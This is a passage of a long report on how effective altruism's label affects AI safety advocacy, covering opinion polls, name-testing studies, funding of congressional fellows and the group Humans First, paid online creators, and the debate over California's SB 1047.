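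When the Pulse researchers described EA to people who hadn't heard of it, 57 per cent reacted positively, 36 per cent neutrally and 7 per cent negatively. *Pulse 2024*, which covers the first wave of 4,890 respondents, reports that 64 per cent reacted positively. Positive reactions fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education, and by 2025 the idea appealed to 67 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans. But the description was friendlier than the one a voter would first hear from a hostile politician. It presented EA as a way of finding cost-effective charities and mentioned AI only at the end of a list of causes.

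In 2025, 65 to 70 per cent of those who knew EA viewed it positively and 20 to 28 per cent viewed it negatively. These percentages come from very few people, since 1 per cent of 5,600 is 56.

### What FTX changed

Of the people who passed the strict test in 2025, those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who hadn't. FTX may not account for the whole gap, because people who follow financial scandals probably differ from others in other ways too. However, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that only 13 of 233 students who had come across EA mentioned FTX or Sam Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it.

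Members of the movement reacted much more strongly. Among 951 who gave satisfaction scores for before and after the collapse, 43 per cent became less satisfied, 53 per cent did not change and 4 per cent became more satisfied. A statistic called the probability of superiority puts this in one number by adding half of those who did not change to all those who were happier before:

42.7 + (0.5 × 53.2) = 69.3 per cent

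A result of 50 per cent would have meant no overall change. More than 30 per cent of members also said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders.

EA's reputation therefore suffered most among the people who knew it best. A congressional aide or a union's policy officer is far more likely than an average voter to know who funds a think tank. The 2023 summary reports claims that FTX caused unusual alarm among people in policy work, though one author guessed that effective altruists in that field overestimate how much outsiders care. No published survey of legislative staff or union officials appears to have settled the question. The surveys suggest that few members of a union considering a coalition would have noticed a partner's EA tie in 2025, but they don't show whether the union's allies in the legislature would have.

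Evidence from after September 2026, when the Trump administration's attacks on EA became prominent, is thin. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to launch the movement, claims in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it, citing The Economist. Pulse had found a majority of that kind before the attacks, so his claim does not show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the movement was growing again and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York, but conference-goers are mostly people whom the label has not put off. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that a third of Americans saw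 a high risk of human extinction from AI, but people's views of the danger do not show what they think of those who warn about it.

### Which names people like

Effective altruists had argued about their name for years before anyone tested it in public. In *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"* (2021), the head of EA Funds, a grant-making programme, made the case for dropping the name. He wrote that "altruist" sounded like a claim to moral superiority and that "effective" implied that other people were ineffective. During a ballot campaign in Zurich, city officials had asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective. About half the attendees at a 2019 meeting of the movement's leaders did not call themselves effective altruists. He described all this as intuition and anecdote, and asked for proper surveys.

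Open Philanthropy later gave Rethink Priorities $88,240 for such tests. The project's funding page, *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, lists the decisions at stake, including whether to stop promoting EA and put the effort into other brands or single causes.

Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in November 2024, all using a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal". One study divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups, which saw only names, only descriptions, or both. Most names did worse when shown alone, mainly because more people stayed neutral about words they didn't understand. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well in all three groups. "Longtermism" did badly in all three, and people picked it most often as the item they liked least.

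In another study, about 1,200 British adults saw names with descriptions. Four of the average ratings follow, with the estimated share of people who would rate AI safety above each alternative.

| Name, shown with a description | Average liking (1 to 7) | Would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
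| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

"Effective altruism" scored about the same as "effective giving". Even longtermism scored above the scale's midpoint of 4, so most of these differences are in how much people approved. Global catastrophic risk reduction, a broad idea, did as well as AI safety and pandemic preparedness, while action on climate change, a specific cause, did no better than effective altruism. Rethink Priorities cited these results to correct an automatic summary posted under the study, which claimed that specific causes had generally beaten broad ideas. An organisation therefore doesn't have to confine itself to AI to have a more popular name.

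These scores combine opinions of a name with opinions of the idea behind it. The description of longtermism mentioned a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", whereas in the American study the description of catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics and nuclear war. Each person also rated several items in turn, which encourages comparison. Someone who sees only one of the names in a newspaper might react less strongly to it.

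The remaining study varied the descriptions of eight causes and gave no names. About 1,400 US adults saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. For AI, the moderate description was about making it safe "through research and regulation", and the more controversial one was about threats that could cause human extinction. The controversial descriptions generally did worse. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but the two descriptions of pandemic preparedness did equally well, even though one mentioned the destruction of humanity. This suggests that talk of catastrophe does not always put people off, at least when they have recently lived through the danger.

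The results also give advocates a reason to distrust their own guesses. Before publication, the researchers invited forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market, to bet on six of the comparisons. The forecasters collectively got four wrong. For instance, they expected British respondents to prefer effective altruism to catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety.

In 2025 the same team tested slogans for the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a survey of 1,453 US adults, taglines containing "doing good better", a phrase from the title of a 2015 book by William MacAskill, attracted less support and curiosity than others. The researchers had not predicted this, so they ran a second experiment with 1,006 people and pairs of slogans that differed only in that phrase. "Doing the most good" won clearly both times. Whether a sentence called EA a "movement", a "project" or a "research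 field" made little difference.

The public record of this work is incomplete. *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc* reports that more than 80 per cent of the team's projects are private commissions, including tests of names for organisations. EA groups may therefore know more about how their names perform than they have published.

### Whether a sponsor's name changes support for a policy

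None of these studies shows that a bill loses votes when effective altruists support it. A person may dislike the word "longtermism" but still want safety tests for AI, or like the idea of effective charity but distrust a law that rich donors have paid to promote. To measure the effect of a source cue, an experiment must keep the policy the same and change only who backs it.

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) is the best-known experiment of this kind. He gave liberal and conservative American students a description of either a very generous or a very harsh welfare programme. Among students who read nothing about the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. Students who also read that either the Democrats or the Republicans in Congress supported the programme mostly followed their party, so that liberals backed harsh welfare when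 Democrats did and conservatives backed generous welfare when Republicans did. They denied that the party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people. A later experiment in the same paper found that the party's position changed what people assumed about the programme's facts and its moral meaning, so they could feel that they were judging it on its merits.

A larger study suggests that arguments still persuade people who know their party's leader disagrees. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested 24 current policy issues on 4,531 Americans. They randomly varied whether people read an argument for one side and whether they learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side. The leader's position often moved people more than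 the argument did, but the argument moved them about as much whether or not they knew the leader disagreed. If AI policy works the same way, a Republican who hears that Trump opposes a testing law will support it less, but a good argument for the law will still win back some of that support.

Cohen's students knew what Democrats and Republicans stood for and which side they were on, but 98 per cent of Americans couldn't say what effective altruism (EA) is. For them, "effective altruists support this bill" carries little information until someone they trust tells them what to make of it. A president who attacks EA provides that information, and part of any effect would come from the president's own standing. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) found that Americans moved away from a policy when the other party's leader endorsed it, while an endorsement from their own leader did little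 to win them over. An attack that ties EA to Democrats might therefore do more damage among Republicans than one that calls it strange.

Funding for an unfamiliar organisation is a closer parallel to an EA grant. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group and found that information about the group's donors could weaken the advertisement's effect. But the advertisement was about an election candidate, and many people distrust anonymous donors in elections.

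No published experiment appears to have named an effective altruist (EA) or "doomer" sponsor for an AI policy and measured support for the policy. Rethink Priorities has planned comparisons of AI and general EA framings, but these would test how advocates describe their own work. Such an experiment on sponsors would be simple to run. Researchers would show everyone the same bill and randomly credit it to nobody, an EA-funded group, "AI doomers" or a trade union. Some respondents would also read a critic's account of EA, since most would not otherwise recognise it. By the standard formula, detecting a fall in support from 50 to 45 per cent would take about 1,600 people in each group, which is feasible for an ordinary opinion survey. Testing the effect on legislators' staff would be much harder, because there are fewer of them and they rarely answer surveys.

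### Agreeing with activists but refusing to join them

Even if a label doesn't change people's opinion of a policy, it may discourage them from joining those who campaign for it. Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues tested this in *The ironic impact of activists* (2013) by studying attitudes to feminists and environmentalists. Americans' descriptions of typical members of each group were overwhelmingly negative and included "man-hating" and "tree-hugger". Students were less willing to befriend activists who held protest rallies than ones who raised money at social events. In the last study, 140 people read an article about climate change and the need to live more sustainably. The researchers told one group that the article's author was an environmentalist who organised rallies outside chemical laboratories, told another that the author organised fundraising events, and told a third nothing about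 activism. The first group was the least inclined to take up the article's advice.

All three groups read the same article, so the difference came from the author. But the fundraiser was also an environmentalist, and did no worse than the author with no stated activism. People seem to have reacted to the stereotype of the militant activist, which the name alone did not bring to mind. Conduct also mattered in later experiments on extreme tactics. If the same holds for AI safety, a sober institute could shed some of the "doomer" stereotype by behaving differently. However, the experiment measured willingness to do things like recycle, and a union that endorses a bill takes a more public risk.

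Feminism is the best-studied case of people who share a movement's aims but refuse its name. Alyssa Zucker's *Disavowing Social Identities* (2004) found that, among women who held basic feminist beliefs, those who called themselves feminists reported more activism for women's rights than those who did not. The stigma of being called a feminist may have kept the others from acting, or women who were already active may have had more reason to adopt the name. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

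In *Effects of Stereotypes about Feminists on Feminist Self-Identification* (2007), Roy, Weibust and Miller gave college women a paragraph with positive stereotypes of feminists, one with negative stereotypes, or neither. Women who read the positive paragraph were more likely to call themselves feminists afterwards, but the researchers did not follow them to see whether they campaigned more. Supporters' reluctance to adopt a label may do little harm to a movement that mainly needs votes and endorsements, but much more to one that needs volunteers.

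### Renaming in practice

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said it changed its name because it was working more with donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. This fundraising reason would have made sense even if the old name carried no stigma. In the new name, "coefficient" refers to a multiplier, and its first syllable suggests cooperation. The general public had few associations with the old name, since only 4 per cent of Americans said they knew it when Rethink Priorities asked earlier that year. Those who did know it were donors, grantees, journalists and opponents.

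Critics kept track of the organisation after its name change. Scribner's 2026 article on the Trump administration's hostility to EA gives both names, so readers can connect the new name to the old grants. AFP reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, has described EA-linked organisations as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics can use that phrase whatever the organisations call themselves, because it refers to their money and connections.

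Two governments took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI testing bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping its initials and most of its work. Three days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government added that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with AI's effects on society, objected more to the loss of bias from the institute's remit than to the new name.

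The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would support American innovation. He also told it to resist burdensome foreign rules. But the centre kept the task of testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, which had been central to the old institute's work.

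Nobody seems to have counted how often critics still use the two institutes' old names, but opponents of "safety" had little reason to keep attacking the word after persuading a government to drop it. In the American case, the critics were in office and chose the new name. Coefficient Giving could choose its own name but had no control over what its opponents said about it.

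## Effective altruist money in Washington: congressional fellows and Humans First

Coefficient Giving publishes a list of its grants, and reporters and opponents have traced its money to two projects. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for experts in AI and biotechnology to work in Congress and federal agencies. Humans First organises conservatives against the big AI companies. Both had to explain their links to effective altruist (EA) money. Horizon kept placing fellows, while Humans First gave up its left wing about a month after the accusation.

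### Horizon's fellows

Few congressional staff know much about AI, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of experts who work in government, so a host can get a specialist without paying for one. TechCongress, founded by a former House staffer, used this arrangement before Horizon and has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices in about a decade, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon began in 2022 with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It trains its fellows and helps them find a host for one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

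Politico brought the funding to national attention in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI companies and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that would write much of any AI law.

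Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows shouldn't work on issues their funder has an interest in. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with ties to Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to mask its own role, and called for full disclosure.

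Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship had no policy goals, did not choose offices for its fellows and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme would be ideologically diverse and require no particular worldview, so it doesn't prove that Horizon screened anyone. Horizon's own page on the fellowship no longer carried the wording about shared interests, which made Zwetsloot's reply look less candid.

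Much of this criticism would apply to any rich funder, even one without the EA label. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is a main backer of a Federation of American Scientists scheme that has put at least 24 fellows in government posts, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. The watchdog objected that many of those posts matched Schmidt's financial interests, and thought the federation had tried to hide one fellow's link to him after a press report.

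The label also carried less power in Washington in 2023 than the coverage suggests. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a biosecurity researcher who told Politico that the movement's arrival was "an epic infiltration", and who asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with EA-linked funders. In Link and Phelan's terms, the people using the label had less power in that field than the people it described.

### RAND, Paul Christiano and the letter to NIST

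RAND, a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government, had more to lose because it depends on a reputation for neutrality. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had long-standing EA ties, could decide how to spend the money. That April, a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't finished, and said its rules stop funders from influencing its findings.

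Not all RAND researchers shared Matheny's outlook. Marek Posard, a sociologist there, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor its accelerationist rival was "particularly helpful" to policy, though he denied that anyone could push an ideology through RAND.

In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They had heard that NIST planned to fund outside research without an open competition, and Politico identified RAND as the expected partner. The leaders complained that AI safety papers often cited one another and lacked the scrutiny usual in established sciences, and they asked NIST to hold applicants to normal scientific standards. NIST said it had made no funding decision and was considering a competitive process.

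The committee complained about procedure and scientific quality, and an agency that skips competition for any favoured partner would invite that complaint. Still, members rarely write such letters about small research awards, and press coverage of RAND's donors may have prompted this one. The committee had a Horizon fellow at the time of Politico's October report, so its leaders evidently did not object to all EA-funded help.

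The next dispute was over Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped to develop the method of training language models on human ratings. He had also estimated a roughly one-in-five chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. In March 2024 the journalist Sharon Goldman, citing unnamed sources, reported that NIST staff objected to his EA ties and were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed him head of AI safety the following month. No resignations over it seem to have become public. That August the institute signed agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

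Congress also kept inviting people with EA ties to testify. In September 2024 Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Sam Altman. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Nobody seems to have counted such invitations before and after the Politico story, so a modest drop could have gone unnoticed.

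### Horizon after the publicity

A mid-2025 recruitment notice, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, listed more than 85 fellows and alumni. It appeared on an EA job board, so Horizon was not avoiding the movement. By November 2025, nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices had taken fellows, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. So had the Heritage Foundation, one of the most influential conservative think tanks. A 2026 advertisement on a Rutgers University jobs board offered between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year and listed placements at the White House and the Department of War. These sources record who accepted a fellow, so they would not show which offices quietly declined one.

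The Washington Examiner, writing for conservative readers, focused on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over foreign ones. His office would not say whether the fellow had worked on it. A source close to Horizon said fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. The evidence of influence was the timing and two fellows' published profiles, which mentioned export controls. Politico had published Stretton's criticism and part of Horizon's reply two years earlier.

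Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill that December. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had lobbied hard against it, so the defeat is weak evidence of the label's effect. A second report, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, made the same complaint about journalism. It noted that The Argument, a centre-left outlet, had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and later published articles critical of AI companies.

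### Declared and discovered sponsors

Edward Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) studies the consultants that companies and advocacy groups hire to get citizens to write to legislators or attend meetings. Many of these citizens hold the views they express, so Walker reserves the word "astroturf" for campaigns that hide their sponsor, invent supporters, or pay or pressure people to take part.

Several experiments suggest that hiding a sponsor is risky. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) found that front groups could move opinion in a company's favour, but that people thought worse of the company once they learned it was responsible. In *Poisoning the Well* (Walker and Le, 2023), people who read about a local group that turned out to be a front became less trusting of advocacy groups in general.

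Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when one side reveals a damaging fact about itself first. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found that mock jurors held damaging facts against a side less when its own lawyer brought them up first. This may be because the admission makes the speaker more believable, or because jurors assume a fact can't be very bad if someone volunteers it. But Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors what the tactic was for, and AI safety groups have opponents who would do the same.

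Groups gamble on concealment anyway, and it is easy to see why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an EA tie costs a group 8 units of standing if it declares the tie and 20 if an opponent exposes it. If *q* is the chance of exposure, then hiding the tie is the better bet when

20*q* < 8, or *q* < 0.4

*q* may be low for an obscure charity with no enemies, but it was close to 1 for an AI group in 2026 whose founders were named in state incorporation papers and whose backer's grants were listed online.

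Horizon's tie to Open Philanthropy was more openly disclosed. Horizon's website listed fellows and where they worked, and Open Philanthropy had announced the fellowship on its own site. Politico connected these facts and presented them in a hostile way, but it exposed little that Horizon had denied. That may be why the story did so little damage. An equally good explanation is that the congressional offices were getting free expertise they couldn't easily replace. The offices that responded to reporters mostly said that the senator or committee made the decisions. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time.

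### How Humans First began

Humans First had nothing comparable to offer its allies. It wanted to be a popular movement, and a movement's standing depends on whether its members joined for their own reasons.

The fullest account of Humans First's origins is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which gives it a reason to favor the group, though several of the article's findings are unflattering. Joe Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's "War Room" podcast, had used the phrase "humans first" for his own views by May 2025. He opposes transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, and thinks AI doomers exaggerate. That summer he began talks with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and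 lobbying nonprofit. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First.

Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with two wings. Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party organiser who had helped arrange the rally before the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, led the right wing. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left. In their main campaign, they asked politicians to refuse money from the large AI companies and their investors. Spitfire News reported that Kremer also took a delegation to the speaker of the Florida House to demand a vote on a state AI bill.

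### Schachtel's accusation

That month, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel described Humans First in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* as a front the EA movement used to promote a programme of censorship to conservatives. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, shared an article by Schachtel making this case while Humans First was holding a public meeting in a Manhattan church. His post calling the group "a censorship power play" drew over 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the article "troubling". Sacks had made a broader version of the charge in November 2025, when he blamed Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" for Americans' poor opinion of AI (Fortune, 2025).

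Some of what Schachtel alleged is true, as Transformer and NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* confirm.

| Schachtel's claim | What other accounts show |
|---|---|
| Two CAIS employees incorporated the group | True: Transformer names Zhang and Agarwal |
| CAIS had received over $12 million from Moskovitz's foundation | Roughly right: over $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer |
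| CAIS recruited Allen to attract conservatives | Disputed: Allen told NBC News that nobody had "head-hunted and stooged" him |
| Ordinary people were largely absent | Doubtful: close to 75 people attended the New York meeting, including a teacher and worried neighbours |
| The purpose was censorship | Unsupported: Schachtel names no rule on speech that the group had proposed |

In a later article, The Dossier claimed NBC had acknowledged that EA supporters built the group to make their priorities palatable to conservatives, but NBC News had attributed that idea to Schachtel. He also dismissed NBC's report as sympathetic because, he wrote, the "EA-adjacent" Tarbell Center for AI Journalism paid the reporter's salary.

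Humans First's funding is still partly secret. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated the group and given it an initial loan, which it would repay from donations. By August it had repaid nothing. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group did not answer when asked about other funders. She told the Washington Examiner for *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had given CAIS nothing for several years. Her first statement is literally consistent with the record, since the documented money went from his foundation to CAIS and from CAIS to the group. No public document shows that the loan came out of his grants, but those grants made it easier for CAIS to lend.

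The respondents differed in how much they conceded. Ornstein disclosed the loan. Allen defended his own independence, and many of his listeners had reason to believe him. CAIS tried to distance itself, writing on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", a statement anyone could compare with its grant history. Kremer later said she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. This is plausible, since few Americans know what it is, but it does not address the charge about who set up the organisation she led.

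### What Humans First lost and kept

In April, a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it would become a conservative group chaired by Kremer and that its progressives would form a separate organisation. The Dossier presented this change as a confession. McCoy worked on the separation and then left. Allen also left, because he had wanted a nonpartisan movement.

The accusation probably helped to cause the split. Transformer argues that it played a significant part, because critics such as Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen had influence with Trump, who distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. Kremer instead points to differences in how the two sides talked, and says that neither side's members would have trusted an organisation that included the other. Many left–right alliances break up for such reasons without any scandal, but this one ended only about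 a month after it became public.

If Humans First dropped its progressives to satisfy conservative critics, the move failed. In June a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a right-wing watchdog, objected that the group used a progressive fundraising platform. Berrien complained in *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, that the group was using a left-wing network to set up its protests. Logan Dobson, of the consulting firm Targeted Victory, claimed, apparently wrongly, that the protesters in one photograph were AI-generated. Nathan Leamer, who speaks for an AI industry super PAC's advocacy arm, attacked Kremer, the chair of Humans First, over 6 January, comparing her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

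Humans First kept its conservative allies. On 18 May, two months after Sacks's post, more than 60 Trump supporters signed its letter asking the president to have the most powerful AI models vetted and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bannon was among them, and he almost certainly knew about the row over his former colleague. In June Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, relaying the Washington Post, placed Kremer among the most prominent conservatives opposing Silicon Valley's influence on AI policy. She was meeting members of Congress in July. Her long record with Trump probably protected her, as Randolph's anticommunism had protected Rustin, because few people could accuse her of being a progressive.

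The group also shifted its focus to data centres, and in September it began a bus tour against them. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates in close races. Data centres were already unpopular, and residents worried about their electricity bills could oppose them without holding any view on AI safety. Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026) quotes demands for local control and an end to corporate welfare, and mentions neither CAIS nor effective altruism. When the bus reached Utah, one of the group's advisers volunteered that the group had started in AI safety, according to Fox 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County*. The tour finished in San Francisco with stops outside several AI companies. Al Bayan (2026),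 an Emirati newspaper, lists Anthropic among them, even though critics consider the group a front for Anthropic's friends.

Some local progressives were concerned about a different stigma. Before a July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, they emailed the organiser, Renee Spaziani, because they had heard that Humans First was a conservative group. Reporters then told her about Kremer's role in the 6 January rally. She went ahead with the protest, and more than 30 people took part, including Democrats, Republicans and people who belonged to neither party. Few of them knew anything about Humans First except its name, and Transformer's report does not mention anyone there raising the group's EA funding.

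Humans First therefore seems to have lost both its claim to unite left and right and the man whose phrase it had taken as its name when CAIS's role was exposed. It kept its standing with the conservatives it most wanted. Because the group had not mentioned CAIS's role, critics could present the incorporation papers as a discovery. It is impossible to know whether the group would have done better by announcing the loan at its launch. Sacks might have attacked it anyway, since he objected to its purpose and donors as well as its silence.

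People from the same network have since taken a similar risk. Irreplaceable, a campaign to pause AI and put it under public control, launched on 28 August 2026 and recruited students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Ornstein is a strategist for the campaign. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, the campaign pays organisers $2,000 a week and names no donors, and an announcement to the EA community described it as originating from CAIS. A sceptic called it astroturf within weeks of the launch.

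### Payments to online creators

AI safety groups have also paid people who already have an audience. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2023 pause letter, has funded 30 projects since launching a "digital media accelerator" in 2025, and the accelerator's application form mentions a plan to spend $100,000 a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports both figures. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors videos directly. Its own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society.

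FLI was open about the programme. Its website invited applications, and its head of communications told reporters how many projects there were. But a creator could still take a grant without most viewers knowing. No published audit appears to show how many of the 30 projects named FLI on screen or in a caption. US consumer rules require people who endorse a product to disclose payment, but it is less clear that they cover a video arguing that AI is dangerous.

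Recipients did not always agree with their funders. Hank Green, whose SciShow channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Undisclosed payments to creators caused a controversy for Chorus, a Democratic programme. In August 2025 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that it offered creators up to $8,000 a month under contracts that restricted what they could say about the money. Chorus disputed parts of the account, but the creators spent the following days explaining the contracts instead of discussing politics. FLI's grants have not caused a controversy on that scale, perhaps because FLI has been open about the programme or because its opponents have not yet checked the captions for disclosures.

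## California's bills: SB 1047 and its successors

Critics were attacking the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) over its EA money long before it lent money to Humans First. In 2024 its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored Senate Bill 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Sponsors of California bills are outside organisations that promote them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill. Both houses passed it, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in 2025, and two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. He made the final decision on all four bills, but much besides the EA label changed between them.

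### What SB 1047 would have required

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis, describes the bill as it stood that March. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or with similar abilities, which did not yet publicly exist. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out certain "hazardous capabilities". A model had such a capability if it made any of these much easier:

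- causing mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- doing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- doing the same amount of damage through criminal acts the model carried out by itself
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could not rule these out could still train the model, but it had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write a safety protocol and run tests after training. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and set out plans for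 a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. The final version applied to models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million to fine-tune, according to The Verge Today. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that an early draft created a new state division to oversee developers, but the final version gave oversight to a nine-member board inside an existing agency. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". A group that campaigns for AI transparency had admired the original bill, but complained in Tech Policy Press that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

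### Supporters and opponents

The committee's analysis lists 41 organisations that supported the bill in April 2024, including its three sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. Many of the others were AI safety research groups, student societies and small technology firms. The only union in favour was the District Council of Iron Workers. The nine registered opponents were all business or trade associations.

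By September the bill's supporters were much more varied. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) lists the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), with nearly two million members, and the Latino Community Foundation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, with 160,000 members, and the National Organization for Women (NOW), with about 500,000, also supported the bill. So did Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

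These allies had their own reasons for supporting the bill. In its letter, SAG-AFTRA raised the problem of pornographic deepfakes of its members, which SB 1047 did not address. NOW's president told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Both groups also repeated the sponsors' warnings about catastrophe. SAG-AFTRA had stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature and wrote to Newsom only on 9 September. It may have been wary of the sponsors, but it was also trying to pass two bills of its own that session.

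Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against the bill. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against it. The Verge Today reports that eight Californian Democrats in Congress opposed it, as did San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

### How opponents argued

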